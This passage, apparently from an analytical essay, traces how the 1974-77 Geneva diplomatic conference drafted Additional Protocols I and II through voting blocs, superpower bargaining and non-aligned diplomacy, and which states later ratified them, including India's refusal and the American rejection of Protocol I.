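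Mantilla lists 19 states that spoke for strict rules in 1974 and eight that spoke against them. The division only partly followed the Cold War blocs. West Germany and Norway were on the strict side with Syria, China and India, while Finland and Uruguay joined the United States, Britain and France. The Soviet Union is also listed among the eight, although in the narrative Mantilla describes it as supporting the strict side until late in the year.

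The 27 speakers made up little more than a fifth of the delegations. Only four came from the 34 African states on the attendance list, and only eight of the 19 strict states belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement. Small delegations had to follow three main committees and a fourth on weapons at the same time. The United States, by contrast, sent 26 people, including three generals. The Americans noticed that debates in the weapons committee often stopped for lack of speakers. Language probably mattered too, since Arabic became a working language only at the end of the third session, in 1976, after the hardest bargaining over civilians.

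### From the open committee to the working group

Sultan would open a general discussion on each article, then send the article and all proposed amendments to a working group under Baxter. Any delegation could attend. The group kept no verbatim record, so the full committee learned what had happened from Baxter's written summary and the draft he attached. The committee could reject or amend his text, and it voted on some passages without recording how each state voted.

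The group met often and argued at length, and Mantilla is careful not to call it a cover for American control. But the rapporteur, Baxter, decided when a consensus was emerging and how to word it. British diplomats valued his reports because they took an American point of view that often matched their own. One wrote that Baxter steered the drafting towards Western views "without this being at all apparent". Some delegations did notice, and the Swedes and Norwegians complained that parts of the reports gave only Baxter's opinion.

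Ordinary members of the group could still change the text. In 1974 the committee agreed that a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Western officers had worried about how such a rule would affect their troops. Kuwait got "he or she" in the sentence replaced with "such person".

Between the first and second sessions, the Soviet Union approached the United States. An American cable of 8 November 1974 records a Soviet delegate repeatedly urging private talks, and the two delegations met on 1 February 1975, two days before the conference resumed. They found their positions largely similar and kept consulting until at least 1977. Mantilla calls the result "leadership capture". The two rivals agreed privately on terms both could accept, won their allies' support and guided the texts through the committee. In the formal meetings, an American would introduce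 a draft, a Soviet delegate would endorse it, and both would warn against reopening the compromise.

The Soviet Union's motive is less certain. Mantilla thinks Soviet officials enjoyed condemning the West until they realised that strict rules would bind their own army. They may never have wanted such rules. The American delegation wrote in June 1974 that the Soviet bloc sided with developing countries on wars of national liberation but was open to compromise on other issues and had co-sponsored some American proposals. *The 1974 Diplomatic Conference on Humanitarian Law* (1975), a journal article, describes the bloc as quietly supporting more vocal delegations such as India, Nigeria and Tanzania. Either way, the majority's strength on civilian protection depended partly on a superpower that did not share its aims.

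Attendance by non-aligned states also fell. A confidential British report on the 1975 session described Third World attendance in Committee III as "patchy" and the contributions as few. It noted the absence of a combative Syrian delegate and suggested that many governments had lost interest after winning recognition for wars of national liberation the year before, because the remaining rules were more technical.

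Egypt largely took over as spokesman. Three of its principal delegates were professors of international law, and one of them, Georges Abi-Saab, had been Baxter's student at Harvard. In 1974, American delegates had already found the Egyptians helpful in moving others away from positions the Americans considered extreme. A 1975 British telegram credited behind-the-scenes work by the United States and Egypt for an acceptable text on attacks against dams and other dangerous installations. Egypt may have won concessions from the superpowers in return, and Mantilla thinks it probably moderated their views. But when a group relies on one broker, the compromises it gets depend on that broker's judgment of which are worthwhile.

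### How "feasible" entered the text

An early ICRC draft said that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were not civilian, and must hold their fire if they could not. British officials objected that a commander would never have the data to decide this, such as the size of the civilian population nearby. In a related article, they replaced "never" with "not" and wanted to outlaw only intentionally indiscriminate attacks. By 1974, the British and American delegations both planned to replace "necessary" precautions with "feasible" ones.

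Mantilla compared those plans with what the conference adopted. The table follows his comparison and adds the wording of Protocol I.

| Issue | Stricter version | What Britain and the United States wanted | Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a target | Make sure it is not civilian, or hold fire | Take "feasible" steps | Do "everything feasible" to verify it |
| Harm to nearby civilians | Cause none | Make "feasible" efforts to minimise it | Take "all feasible precautions" to avoid it, and in any event minimise it |
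| Advantage that may justify some harm | No weighing of harm against advantage | Military advantage, with no limiting adjectives | A "concrete and direct" military advantage |
| Civilians who take part in fighting | Lose protection only while they do so | No such time limit | Time limit kept |

Western delegations largely got their way in the first two rows. The word "feasible" turns a duty to achieve a result into a duty to make a reasonable effort, and the attacker is the first to judge what is reasonable. George Aldrich, who succeeded Baxter as rapporteur in 1975, acknowledged in his reports on the working group that some of the qualifications were ambiguous. In the last two rows, the majority kept some limits that the British and American governments had told their delegates to resist. It did not get the flat prohibitions that many of its members had demanded.

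The word's success does not prove that the Americans outmanoeuvred everyone else, because some delegates may have concluded after months of discussion that no army could guarantee a result in battle. The working group kept no verbatim record that might have shown whether these delegates were persuaded by argument or steered.

### Rival explanations and missing archives

Mantilla summarises different accounts by two other scholars of how the rules came about. Janina Dill studied the published proceedings and found that the adopted rules matched the American view in key places. Mantilla's files fit that finding and help to explain it, though they also record the defeats over "concrete and direct" and the time limit. Amanda Alexander places the decisive change earlier. In her account, anti-colonialism, anti-imperialism and revulsion at the Vietnam War had already made the new values almost impossible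 to argue against before the conference opened.

Mantilla objects that a change in opinion alone did not move the two governments that defended the old law. They ignored the ICRC's appeals until 1967 and shifted after a series of lopsided votes. He also found no direct evidence in the diplomatic files that atrocities in Vietnam changed American policy on civilians. The Americans were at first concerned about their own prisoners of war. In 1972 Major General George Prugh, the army's chief lawyer and later a member of the 1974 delegation, said that distinguishing civilians from combatants was "virtually impossible". Aldrich wrote after the conference that governments do not make such difficult decisions about the use of force unless something compels them. His remark supports Mantilla's account of why the talks produced binding rules, but it does not show who chose the wording.

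The evidence on who shaped the text comes mostly from one side. Mantilla had no access to Soviet or Third World archives, and he filled gaps in the American files with British accounts. His evidence for Egypt's role as broker, the poor attendance in 1975 and the skill of the American rapporteurs all comes from Western diplomats, who naturally described people who agreed with them as sensible. No minutes of the American-Soviet meetings are available. Aldrich wrote in 1977 that negotiated compromises had settled most of the fundamental disagreements before the 1975 votes, but Mantilla inserted the words "between the US and USSR" when he quoted him. Egyptian or Indian files might show that non-aligned governments knowingly traded the civilian rules for the articles they cared about more.

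## Which 1977 rules did non-aligned states tighten, and which did they loosen?

The articles that non-aligned governments cared about most went to final votes in May and June 1977, at the end of the fourth session, after the committees had finished their drafts. Under the two-thirds rule, abstentions did not count.

Whether a vote tightened or loosened a rule depends on what the rule is compared with. The 1949 Conventions are a fair baseline for Protocol I. For Protocol II, which covers internal wars, the only relevant article in them is common Article 3, a short article requiring humane treatment of people who are not fighting. The committees' own draft is therefore a second baseline for Protocol II, and the two baselines lead to different answers.

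### Wars of national liberation

In 1949 the full law of war applied only between states, so a colonial power could treat an uprising as an internal matter. India's delegate complained in 1977 that imperial governments had done this by calling their colonies overseas parts of their own territory. Article 1(4) of Protocol I rules this out by classifying as international any war in which a people, exercising its right to self-determination, fights colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime. Argentina, Honduras, Mexico, Panama and Peru sponsored the amendment that led to the article, and India and Nigeria also claimed a share in the proposal.

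Israel asked for a separate vote on the paragraph. Mexico objected that the article was a single whole, and the conference refused to divide it. According to the records of the Federal Political Department, 87 states voted for the whole article, only Israel voted against it, and 11 abstained: Britain, Canada, France, Guatemala, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Monaco, Spain, the United States and West Germany.

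The critics' main argument was that humanitarian law should protect people whatever the cause of a war, whereas this paragraph made the motive decide which rules applied. Italy thought it blurred the line between international and internal wars. Israel argued that no government would apply the paragraph to itself, because none would admit to being colonial, alien or racist. It added that a movement without courts or a legal system could not carry out many of the Protocol's duties. Egypt's Abi-Saab replied that an informal group with members from every region had reviewed the other articles and found that only one needed changing, by adding a paragraph to let liberation movements accept the Protocol.

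*Negotiating Civil War*, Henry Lovat's study of how states made the rules for internal conflicts, finds that the 1974 talks on Article 1(4) show how little moral persuasion and technical expertise achieve when delegations do not share the same basic norms. The 21 states that opposed the article in 1974 were outvoted without being convinced, so something else must explain why almost all of them had stopped opposing it by 1977. Britain, which moved to an abstention, explained that it had feared the two sides in such a war would have different duties, but three sessions of drafting had kept their duties equal. It also noted that some of the wars the article's sponsors had in mind had ended since 1974. Portugal, for example, had given up its African colonies. The article had become easier to accept, and losing the vote had given its opponents a reason to help make it workable.

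### Guerrillas and mercenaries

Under the 1949 rules, captured members of a resistance group were prisoners of war only if the group met certain conditions, including wearing a fixed sign recognisable at a distance and carrying arms openly. A guerrilla who met neither of these two conditions could be tried simply for having fought. Governments that supported liberation movements argued that nobody could follow these rules against a modern army and survive.

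Article 44 of Protocol I lowers the requirement. Fighters must still distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing one. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they keep their combatant status if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack. Those who don't do this lose prisoner-of-war status but must receive equivalent protection. The article passed by 73 votes to 1, with 21 abstentions, and Israel again cast the vote against.

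The same clause loosened the demands on guerrillas and tightened those on the armies that captured them. It is less certain whether it helped civilians. The main objection to the article was that soldiers who cannot tell fighters from bystanders are more likely to shoot both. Its defenders answered that guerrillas with no hope of prisoner-of-war status have no reason to follow any of the rules.

Article 47, by contrast, denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war, so a captor may try them merely for taking part. Foreigners had fought for pay in several African wars, and in 1976 an Angolan court sentenced a group of them, four to death. Nigeria led the push for the article, and the plenary adopted it by consensus. The definition is narrow. A mercenary must have been recruited specially for the conflict, must fight in it directly, and must be motivated mainly by private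 gain, with a promise of much higher pay than ordinary soldiers of similar rank receive. He cannot be a national or resident of a warring state, a member of its armed forces, or on official duty for another state's forces. Anyone who fails one of these tests is not a mercenary, so a government can protect its hired foreigners by enlisting them.

This article took protection away from one class of fighter, although minimum guarantees of humane treatment and fair trial still cover those fighters. African governments had argued for Article 1(4) because it extended protection to people with a just cause. By withdrawing protection from people whose cause they considered bad, they gave a second example to critics who opposed judging fighters by motive.

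### An investigator by consent, and a bar on reservations

Pakistan proposed a permanent body to investigate alleged breaches of the law, as did Denmark, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden in a separate joint proposal. States disagreed over whether it could act without the consent of the state under suspicion. Article 90 creates a fact-finding commission of fifteen members that may investigate only where the states concerned have accepted its competence, either in advance by a general declaration or for the particular case. Many governments in the Soviet bloc and among developing countries would not have accepted a compulsory commission. The article therefore adds a standing body to the 1949 rules without obliging reluctant governments to submit to investigation.

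The majority wanted a stricter rule on reservations than it got. Twenty-one countries proposed an article prohibiting reservations to parts of Protocol I. Greece, explaining its abstention, mentioned that it had voted for the articles on wars of national liberation, armed forces, guerrillas, mercenaries and treaty relations, which suggests that these were on the sponsors' list. It complained that the list omitted others it thought basic, including the protection of civilians and the fundamental guarantees for people in enemy hands. If that reading is right, the sponsors were shielding the clauses they had fought for from later reservations and leaving the civilian rules to the general law on reservations.

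A majority supported the proposal, but it fell short of two-thirds. Norway voted against it, considering the ban unnecessary because the Vienna Convention already ruled out such reservations and no delegation had claimed a right to make them. Chile opposed it on principle, arguing that nearly every country had entered reservations to many inter-American treaties and that it had to put its own constitution first. Algeria said it now doubted whether the Protocol would hold together and would watch how other governments behaved before taking a final position.

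### The committee on weapons

On the same day, 31 May, a Mexican proposal also won a majority but not the required two-thirds. Protocol I forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury but names none. A separate committee had discussed particular weapons at all four sessions. According to the Soviet delegate, it had come near agreement only on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect and on the use of mines and booby traps. Napalm and other incendiary weapons remained in dispute. Mexico therefore proposed a permanent body to continue the work, in draft Article 86 *bis* ("bis" marks an article inserted after the numbering was fixed).

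The committee would have had 31 members: six states from each of five regional groups, plus Switzerland as the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's records. A third of the members could call a meeting. The committee would adopt non-binding recommendations by majority on which weapons to ban or restrict, and the depositary could then call a special conference to negotiate an agreement. The new feature was that a majority could put a weapon on the agenda, with no special weight given to the great powers.

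Mexico's delegate explained why developing countries wanted this. He estimated that civilians made up half of the victims in the Second World War and some 80% in Korea and Vietnam. By his count, more than a hundred wars had been fought since 1945, all in developing countries. Kuwait's delegate said that the great powers used small countries as testing grounds. These speeches fit Kinsella's argument in *Hierarchies in the Development of the Laws of War* that delegates debated the rules against unnecessary suffering in such detail because they could use those rules to hold imperial states to account.

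Egypt, Ecuador, Iraq, the Philippines and Sudan spoke as co-sponsors, and Pakistan, Peru, Syria and Tunisia supported them. Switzerland and Norway did too, although Norway thought the drafting was poor. Nigeria said that the African Group considered the article crucial, and recalled that the 1976 non-aligned summit in Colombo had called for a rapid ban on napalm.

The opponents came from both sides of the Cold War, and the United States and East Germany had sponsored the same alternative resolution. The Soviet Union argued that weapons belonged in disarmament talks, where governments could weigh their security as well as humanitarian concerns, and said it would not consider itself bound. France said the same. Aldrich, for the United States, thought it a mistake to tie the proposed committee to the existing ban on superfluous injury, since no reasonable government would restrict a weapon if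 doing so implied that the weapon was already illegal. He expected agreement on a better forum within six months. Canada asked why the proposed committee should have 31 members and why it could only make recommendations. East Germany complained that a committee had rushed the article through. Britain warned that going ahead by majority vote would make progress harder, and said the sponsors had broken off talks on a compromise. Mexico replied that it had always been ready to negotiate but could not accept certain proposals.

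Some delegations claimed that the conference should not discuss weapons. Pakistan's delegate, Hussain, replied that they had taken part in the weapons committee for four years, and in two expert conferences alongside it, without objecting.

Mexico asked for a roll-call. The Federal Political Department records 59 votes in favour, 32 against and 10 abstentions. With 32 votes against, the article needed 64 in favour to pass. The Western states and their friends cast 22 of the votes against, and the Soviet Union and its allies, with Cuba, cast the other ten. Neither group had enough votes to block the article alone. Five of the ten abstentions came from members of the Non-Aligned Movement: Argentina, India, Indonesia, North Korea and Vietnam. If all five had voted with the rest of the movement, the article would have passed with exactly two-thirds.

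India said it shared the aim but disliked adding international committees, especially one without unanimous support. Cuba also agreed with the aim but voted against the proposal because, like the Soviet Union, it wanted the United Nations to deal with disarmament as a whole. The two-thirds rule blocked the majority, as Britain and the United States had hoped in 1973, but only because non-aligned governments were divided. The conference settled for a resolution asking for further talks, which led to the CCW, with its consensus rule.

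### How Protocol II shrank

On Protocol II, developing countries pressed for looser rules. The committees had sent the plenary a draft with articles numbered up to 47, and by the Soviet delegate's count they had adopted all but two by consensus. Mexico's delegate, who had served as rapporteur, described that consensus as approval by the majority and silence from the others.

On 2 June, eight days before the conference closed, Hussain introduced a shorter text. He had found in private conversations that many delegations thought the draft too long and too intrusive, and he feared they would reject it or never ratify it. He wanted rules that everyone could accept and that the people fighting could easily apply. Nothing in them should appear to limit a state's sovereignty, excuse outside intervention or give rebels any status other than that of rebels. He drew partly on a 1975 Canadian proposal,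 and an ICRC lawyer helped with the drafting. The ICRC called the new text the minimum acceptable and asked delegates to cut nothing essential.

The plenary went through the articles in three working days, treating Pakistan's text as a set of amendments to the committee draft. It made many deletions without a vote, including the articles on the legal status of the parties, perfidy, the definition of civilians, the protection of civilian property, civil defence, information about missing people, and co-operation with the ICRC. It also removed the phrase "parties to the conflict", because the wording seemed to give rebels the same standing as the state. Where someone insisted on a vote, the results were as follows.

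| Draft provision of Protocol II | For | Against | Abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the Protocol | 58 | 5 | 29 | Kept |
| No executions of convicted fighters until the war ends | 12 | 26 | 49 | Cut |
| Right to seek a pardon from a death sentence | 16 | 17 | 49 | Cut |
| Broadest possible amnesty | 37 | 15 | 31 | Kept |
| Some rules bind even if the enemy breaks them | 20 | 41 | 22 | Cut |
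| Basic limits on methods of fighting | 19 | 25 | 33 | Cut |
| Protection of an enemy who can no longer fight | 15 | 22 | 42 | Cut |
| Duty to distinguish civilians from fighters | 36 | 19 | 36 | Cut |
| Further detail on protecting civilians from attack | 25 | 30 | 34 | Cut |
| Protection of cultural objects and places of worship | 35 | 15 | 32 | Kept |
| Clause on offers of relief from abroad | 31 | 20 | 25 | Cut |

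The duty to distinguish and the relief clause each won a majority but not the two-thirds required. The duty to distinguish would have passed if one opponent had changed sides. Norway voted to keep it. Earlier in the same meeting, after the conference had cut other protections, Norway had refused to support the article on cultural objects, saying that it could not in conscience give monuments better protection than people.

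Pakistan's text left out the article protecting food, water and other things that civilians need to survive, but a speech by the Holy See's delegate, Monsignor Luoni, saved it. He said that the conference was dismantling the Protocol article by article, and asked how anyone could lightly drop this one. The Soviet Union, Sweden, France and Ecuador supported him, and Iraq suggested that the omission might have been an oversight. Hussain was out of the room when the president asked whether anyone objected to restoring the article, and nobody did. Persuasion worked here, though few governments would want to be seen opposing this article.

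The final Protocol II has 28 articles and is much looser than the committees' draft, but it still adds to the 1949 law, with fuller rules on fair trials, medical care, children, starvation and forced displacement. It covers fewer wars than common Article 3 because it applies only when rebels have a responsible command and hold enough territory to mount sustained operations and carry out the Protocol. Common Article 3 continues to apply below that threshold, as Italy, Belgium and the ICRC put on record, and it still lets the ICRC offer its services.

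### Why governments wanted less

The sovereignty arguments varied. India held that an international treaty on internal war was interference in itself, and that powerful countries with strong propaganda would misuse it against new states. Nigeria, which had fought a civil war over Biafra from 1967 to 1970, said that it alone had applied the Geneva Conventions in a domestic conflict, so it objected to the form of the rules and not to humane conduct. It warned that if a treaty banned reprisals, rebels could massacre civilians while the government felt bound to "fold their arms". Zaire argued that rebels had no legal existence outside the law of their own country. Pakistan had lost its eastern half in 1971, in an internal war that ended with Indian intervention, though Hussain did not mention it.

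Colombia wanted the state itself to decide whether a war met the conditions in Article 1, and Brazil, Chile, Iraq and the Philippines were sympathetic. The ICRC replied that a committee had already considered and rejected the idea, and Colombia withdrew it. The question of who decides stayed open, so in practice a government is free to deny that the Protocol applies.

Hussain's strongest argument was that keeping the ban on wartime executions would sharply reduce the number of states joining, because it conflicted with the laws of several countries. Only 26 states voted against that clause, and it would have passed with 61 votes if the 49 that abstained had supported it. Ten of the abstaining states, including Austria, Belgium, Denmark and West Germany, explained that they wanted to win wider acceptance for the Protocol. Norway suggested instead that governments with difficulties could vote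 for the articles and enter reservations afterwards, which resembles Gilligan's separate limits for each state. Few took up this suggestion, and Sweden doubted that the cuts would bring in more members.

Canada defended the short text on different grounds. The Protocol applied only if rebels were able to implement it, so Canada argued that a long list of duties would limit it to large civil wars with well-organised rebels, while simple rules would cover more conflicts. Norway feared instead that the Protocol would have a high threshold and few rules for the conflicts that met it. Both delegations reasoned from the same clause, and the records of the debate cannot show which was right about its effect in practice.

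### Did the weaker states win?

*Negotiating Civil War* concludes that the 1977 provisions on internal conflict mainly reflected the preferences of materially less powerful states. Lovat argues that these states got what they wanted in the drafting of Protocol II by combining moral and technical authority with principled argument. The votes support much of this. Pakistan set the agenda, India and Nigeria pressed for cuts, and richer states gave up clauses they liked.

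Weaker states were divided over these cuts, however. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement split almost evenly on the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, with about ten on each side and nearly twenty abstaining. Algeria, Libya, Madagascar and Mozambique voted to keep it. Pakistan did not join the movement until 1979. Powerful states also supported some of the cuts. The United States and Canada voted against the same duty, and Aldrich objected that it implied a right for rebels to choose targets. The United States also opposed the clause on reprisals. The less powerful governments that wanted a thin Protocol got one with help from powerful governments that wanted one too or preferred it to none.

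States may tighten the rules that bind others and loosen those that bind themselves, which would explain most of the results. The table lists the main provisions.

| Provision | Who pressed for it | Stricter or looser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1(4), wars of national liberation | Latin American, African and Asian states, with Soviet support | Stricter for colonial and occupying powers | Passed 87 to 1 |
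| Article 44, guerrillas | Supporters of liberation movements | Looser for guerrillas, stricter for their captors | Passed 73 to 1 |
| Article 47, mercenaries | Nigeria and other African states | Stricter for mercenaries, looser for their captors | Passed by consensus |
| Article 90, fact-finding commission | Pakistan, three Nordic states, New Zealand | Slightly stricter | Passed, with consent required |
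| Bar on reservations | 21 states | Stricter | Majority, but short of two-thirds |
| Article 86 *bis*, weapons committee | Mexico and co-sponsors, African Group | Stricter, mainly for states with advanced arms | Failed with 59 to 32 |
| Cuts to Protocol II | Pakistan, India, Nigeria and others | Looser than the draft, stricter than 1949 | 28 articles |

India is the clearest example. Its delegate, Gharekhan, welcomed the vote on wars of national liberation in May and voted against the scope article of Protocol II in June. Guerrillas fighting a foreign occupier gained prisoner-of-war status, but rebels in India gained nothing beyond what Indian law already gave them. Nigeria took much the same position, though it abstained on the scope article.

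Several cases do not fit an explanation based on self-interest, which might cover some of them, but only by assuming a motive for each without evidence. India, Indonesia and Cuba withheld support from a weapons committee that would mostly have restrained better-armed countries. Pakistan, which led the cuts to the rules for internal wars, also proposed a commission that could have investigated Pakistan itself. Syria voted against the scope of Protocol II because it was too narrow, and wanted the Protocol to cover every organised armed group except common bandits. Cameroon voted against it partly for the same reason, adding that the territorial test would encourage rebels to seize land. Afghanistan supported the ban on executions and foresaw no serious conflict with its own law.

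Morocco and Indonesia are the hardest to classify. Both voted for Article 1(4) in 1977, when Moroccan troops were fighting for Western Sahara and Indonesian troops held East Timor. The words "alien occupation" could describe either case, so both governments apparently voted to tighten a rule on themselves. The most likely explanation, based on Israel's objection, is that each government was confident it would never have to admit that the description applied to it.

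## Did the states that shaped the Protocols later join and obey them?

A delegation's vote in Geneva was a poor guide to what its government did next. Morocco and Indonesia both voted for Article 1(4), but Morocco took until 2011 to ratify the two Protocols it had signed in December 1977, and Indonesia has never signed or joined either one.

Switzerland keeps the official lists of parties. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949* lists 174 parties to Protocol I. Andorra became the 175th in June 2025, according to the department's *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2025), and was the first to join since Palestine in 2014. The department lists 170 parties to Protocol II, all of which also belong to Protocol I. No state has withdrawn from either.

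| Year of joining | Protocol I | Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| 1978-79 | 10 | 9 |
| 1980s | 80 | 71 |
| 1990s | 64 | 67 |
| 2000s | 15 | 18 |
| 2010s | 5 | 4 |
| 2020s | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 175 | 170 |

The end of the Cold War explains part of the rise. No member of the Warsaw Pact joined before 1989, although the Soviet Union had helped settle the rules on civilians. A quarter of the 64 states that joined Protocol I in the 1990s had emerged from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia.

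The dates allow a rough test of whether attending the conference made governments quicker to join. By June 1987, ten years after it closed, 65 states had joined Protocol I. Six of these had become independent since the conference, so at most 59 of the roughly 126 states that attended, or 47%, had joined. Thirteen countries, from Djibouti to Brunei, became independent between the end of the conference and the end of 1984, and seven of them, or 54%, joined within ten years of independence. The sample is very small, and most of these countries are small, with few soldiers and no wars to fight. Still, the figures give no sign that missing the drafting made them slower to join.

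The states that have stayed out of Protocol I cluster by region. Twenty-one parties to the 1949 Conventions have not joined it, and 15 of those belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. Ten are in South and Southeast Asia, from Pakistan to Indonesia. Every Latin American and Caribbean state has joined, as has every African state except Eritrea and Somalia. Acharya argues that regions adapt or refuse outside rules, which would lead to such clusters. But neighbouring governments also tend to face similar rebellions and watch each other's armies, which could produce the same pattern without any effect from shared ideas.

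### What the active non-aligned states did

The table covers 14 states that were prominent in the conference or in the events that led to it. Mexico is an observer in the Non-Aligned Movement, and Pakistan and Iran joined only in 1979.

| State | Part in the drafting | Protocol I | Protocol II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Wanted proportionality deleted | 1978 | 1978 |
| Libya | Voted to keep the duty to distinguish civilians in Protocol II | 1978 | 1978 |
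| Syria | Rejected proportionality, wanted a wider Protocol II | 1983 | None |
| Tanzania | Vocal in the first session | 1983 | 1983 |
| Mexico | Proposed the weapons committee | 1983 | None |
| Nigeria | Led on mercenaries, wanted a shorter Protocol II | 1988 | 1988 |
| Algeria | Argued for wider invitations | 1989 | 1989 |
| Egypt | Brokered the rules on civilians | 1992 | 1992 |
| Iraq | Co-sponsored the weapons committee | 2010 | None |
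| Morocco | Voted for Article 1(4) | 2011 | 2011 |
| India | Tabled the Tehran resolution, claimed a share in Article 1(4) | None | None |
| Indonesia | Co-sponsored the Tehran resolution, voted for Article 1(4) | None | None |
| Pakistan | Wrote the shorter Protocol II | Signed only | Signed only |
| Iran | Hosted the 1968 Tehran conference | Signed only | Signed only |

Ghana is the best evidence for Franck's view that a fair hearing can bind even states that lose the argument. Its delegates lost the debate over proportionality, yet Ghana was the first state to ratify the Protocols. Libya followed in June 1978, and the two ratifications brought both Protocols into force that December. Syria, which had lost the same debate, joined Protocol I in 1983. None of the three gave up much by joining, since the proportionality rule mainly restrains armies that carry out long-range air strikes.

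Egypt's case gives less support to the ownership argument. No non-aligned delegation had more influence over the rules on civilians, and Egypt signed the Protocols on the first day possible, but it took fifteen years to ratify them.

Pakistan asked for a shorter Protocol II, and its delegate defended it as a way to attract members, but Pakistan never ratified it. India did not sign it, and Zaire did not join until 2002. Nigeria and the Philippines did join in the 1980s, and nobody can know how many governments would have ratified the longer draft. The ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024) lists 76 states that had accepted the fact-finding commission by June 2024. Pakistan helped to propose the commission but cannot accept it without ratifying Protocol I.

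Some governments accepted rules for wars between states long before they accepted rules for civil wars. Angola joined Protocol I in 1984 and Protocol II in 2019, and Mozambique joined them in 1983 and 2002. Both fought civil wars in between and joined Protocol II only after the fighting had ended. Five states (Iraq, Mexico, North Korea, Syria and Vietnam) have joined only Protocol I. The Philippines joined Protocol II first, in 1986, and put off Protocol I, which has an article on liberation wars, until 2012. Communist and Moro rebels were fighting its army for most of that time, and the government was probably less willing to join a treaty that might make those wars international.

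### India's refusal

India's government has never clearly explained why it has not joined the Protocols. Srinivas Burra, a legal scholar writing in The Wire, an Indian news site, inferred its likely reasons from the conference record. Indian delegates had not opposed new law. One said the world had changed in the 25 years since the Geneva Conventions, and praised liberation movements as the first to respect humanitarian principles.

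Burra identifies three possible Indian objections to the Protocols. India may fear that a separatist movement would invoke Article 1(4) and claim to be fighting an international war. It may still reject the idea of a treaty on internal wars. It may also worry that applying the Protocols in Kashmir, in the north-east or against Maoist rebels in central India would give insurgents political standing.

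He answers each of them. Article 1(4) refers to the UN Charter and a 1970 UN declaration on relations between states, and that declaration arguably excludes many movements that use the language of self-determination. India has since accepted treaties that cover internal wars, including the CCW. The Protocols regulate how people fight without granting anyone political status.

These are good legal answers, but a defence ministry can accept all of them and still refuse to join because the risk it sees is political. An insurgent group could announce that the Protocols applied, foreign governments or campaigners might agree, and India would then have to argue in public about the nature of a war it prefers to call a police matter. Pakistan's absence also matters, because India would take on duties that its most likely enemy had not.

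In 2012 a committee of experts led by a former chief justice, J.S. Verma, recommended that India consider joining both Protocols and let a national institution, such as the National Human Rights Commission, decide whether they applied to a given situation. Its members included a retired lieutenant general and a former legal adviser to the government. The committee added that human rights treaties already bound India to much of what the Protocols contain. India has not taken up the proposal, which resembles the one that Colombia withdrew in 1977.

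India had as good a claim as any non-aligned state to regard the Protocols as its own, but it is not a party to them, so influence over a text is not enough to make a state join.

### How the 1949 Conventions reached everyone

The four Conventions of 1949 are an awkward comparison for advocates of open drafting. About half as many states negotiated them as attended in 1974, yet Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Geneva Conventions* now lists 196 parties, including every UN member state. Protocol I has 89% as many.

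A state that had no part in the 1949 conference could join the Geneva Conventions by accession. A newly independent state could instead declare that it succeeded to the treaties its former ruler had accepted, and so remain bound without a break. *Geneva Conventions for the protection of war victims of 12 August 1949* (2010), a Red Cross list running to the end of 1996, records accessions and successions alongside ordinary ratifications. States have also joined Protocol I by succession. For twelve states on the Swiss list, including Namibia, Croatia and Kazakhstan, the treaty took effect before their documents arrived in Bern.

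Former colonies had their own reasons to accept a text that their rulers had written. The Conventions protected their soldiers if captured, required little of them in peacetime and marked the new countries as states among other states. Algeria's provisional government acceded in 1960, while it was still fighting France and before most governments recognised it.

Drafting by a limited group therefore did not prevent universal acceptance. The comparison does not show that it helped, though, because the 1949 Conventions have been open to states for 28 years longer than the Protocols and place fewer restrictions on how governments fight rebels and choose what to bomb.

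### The American signature and refusal

Western governments left Geneva in 1977 fairly satisfied. In October, NATO's Military Committee examined Articles 35 to 60 of Protocol I, which cover methods of fighting, prisoners and civilians. Its *Humanitarian Law* (1977) concluded that allied delegations had sought, "with a very high degree of success", to keep the rules from hindering necessary military activity. It found the articles acceptable if the allies agreed that the Protocol did not affect nuclear weapons and interpreted nine of the 26 articles in the same way. The committee feared that, if their interpretations differed, a commander from one country might order something that a subordinate from another could not lawfully do.

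The committee's reading of the environmental rule suggests that some of the new law required little of states, and so was shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. Article 35 forbids methods of war that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The committee took this to mean damage that lasts decades and is worse than that on the battlefields of the First World War, so ordinary explosives would rarely cause enough damage to break the rule.

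American officials were just as relaxed. The US Department of Defense's *Protocols I and II* (1977) includes the State Department's request for authority to sign, which advised that neither treaty contained anything unacceptable to the United States. The State Department dismissed the alarming language of Article 1(4) as an attempt by developing countries to confine the rule to southern Africa and the Middle East. The only real dispute was over reprisals, normally unlawful acts that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Defense officials wanted to reserve the right to retaliate against enemy civilians after massive attacks on American ones. The State Department replied that other governments would take such a reservation as a plan to attack civilians. The United States signed in December with the question still open.

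Ten years later the United States refused to ratify Protocol I. The National Security Archive (2023), which obtained many of the internal papers, traces the reversal to a review by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. In 1985 they reported that the United States would need 23 reservations or understandings on 27 articles, which would leave the treaty "too complex to be a reliable codification" of the law. They also recommended a public relations programme to go with the announcement. Douglas Feith, a Defense official, called Protocol I a "pro-terrorist treaty masquerading as humanitarian law". In January 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that he would not seek its approval of Protocol I because the treaty would recognise and protect terrorist groups. He did submit Protocol II, but the Senate has never voted on it.

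Hans-Peter Gasser, the ICRC's senior legal adviser, answered that the Protocol neither recognised such groups nor excused their acts, and that it banned hostage-taking, murder and torture. In a February 1987 interview catalogued by the ICRC (2017), two of his colleagues described the decision as the start of a discussion inside the American government. No later president has asked the Senate to approve Protocol I.

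The articles that non-aligned states fought hardest for thus helped to keep the strongest military power out of the treaty. The National Security Archive calls Article 1(4) the administration's main objection. The chiefs also objected to the rules on indiscriminate attacks and military targets, partly because the treaty did not expressly exclude nuclear weapons. American delegates had done much to write those rules. The State Department had thought Article 1(4) harmless in 1977, but a new administration and years of concern about terrorism changed how Washington read the same text.

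### Late ratification and reservations

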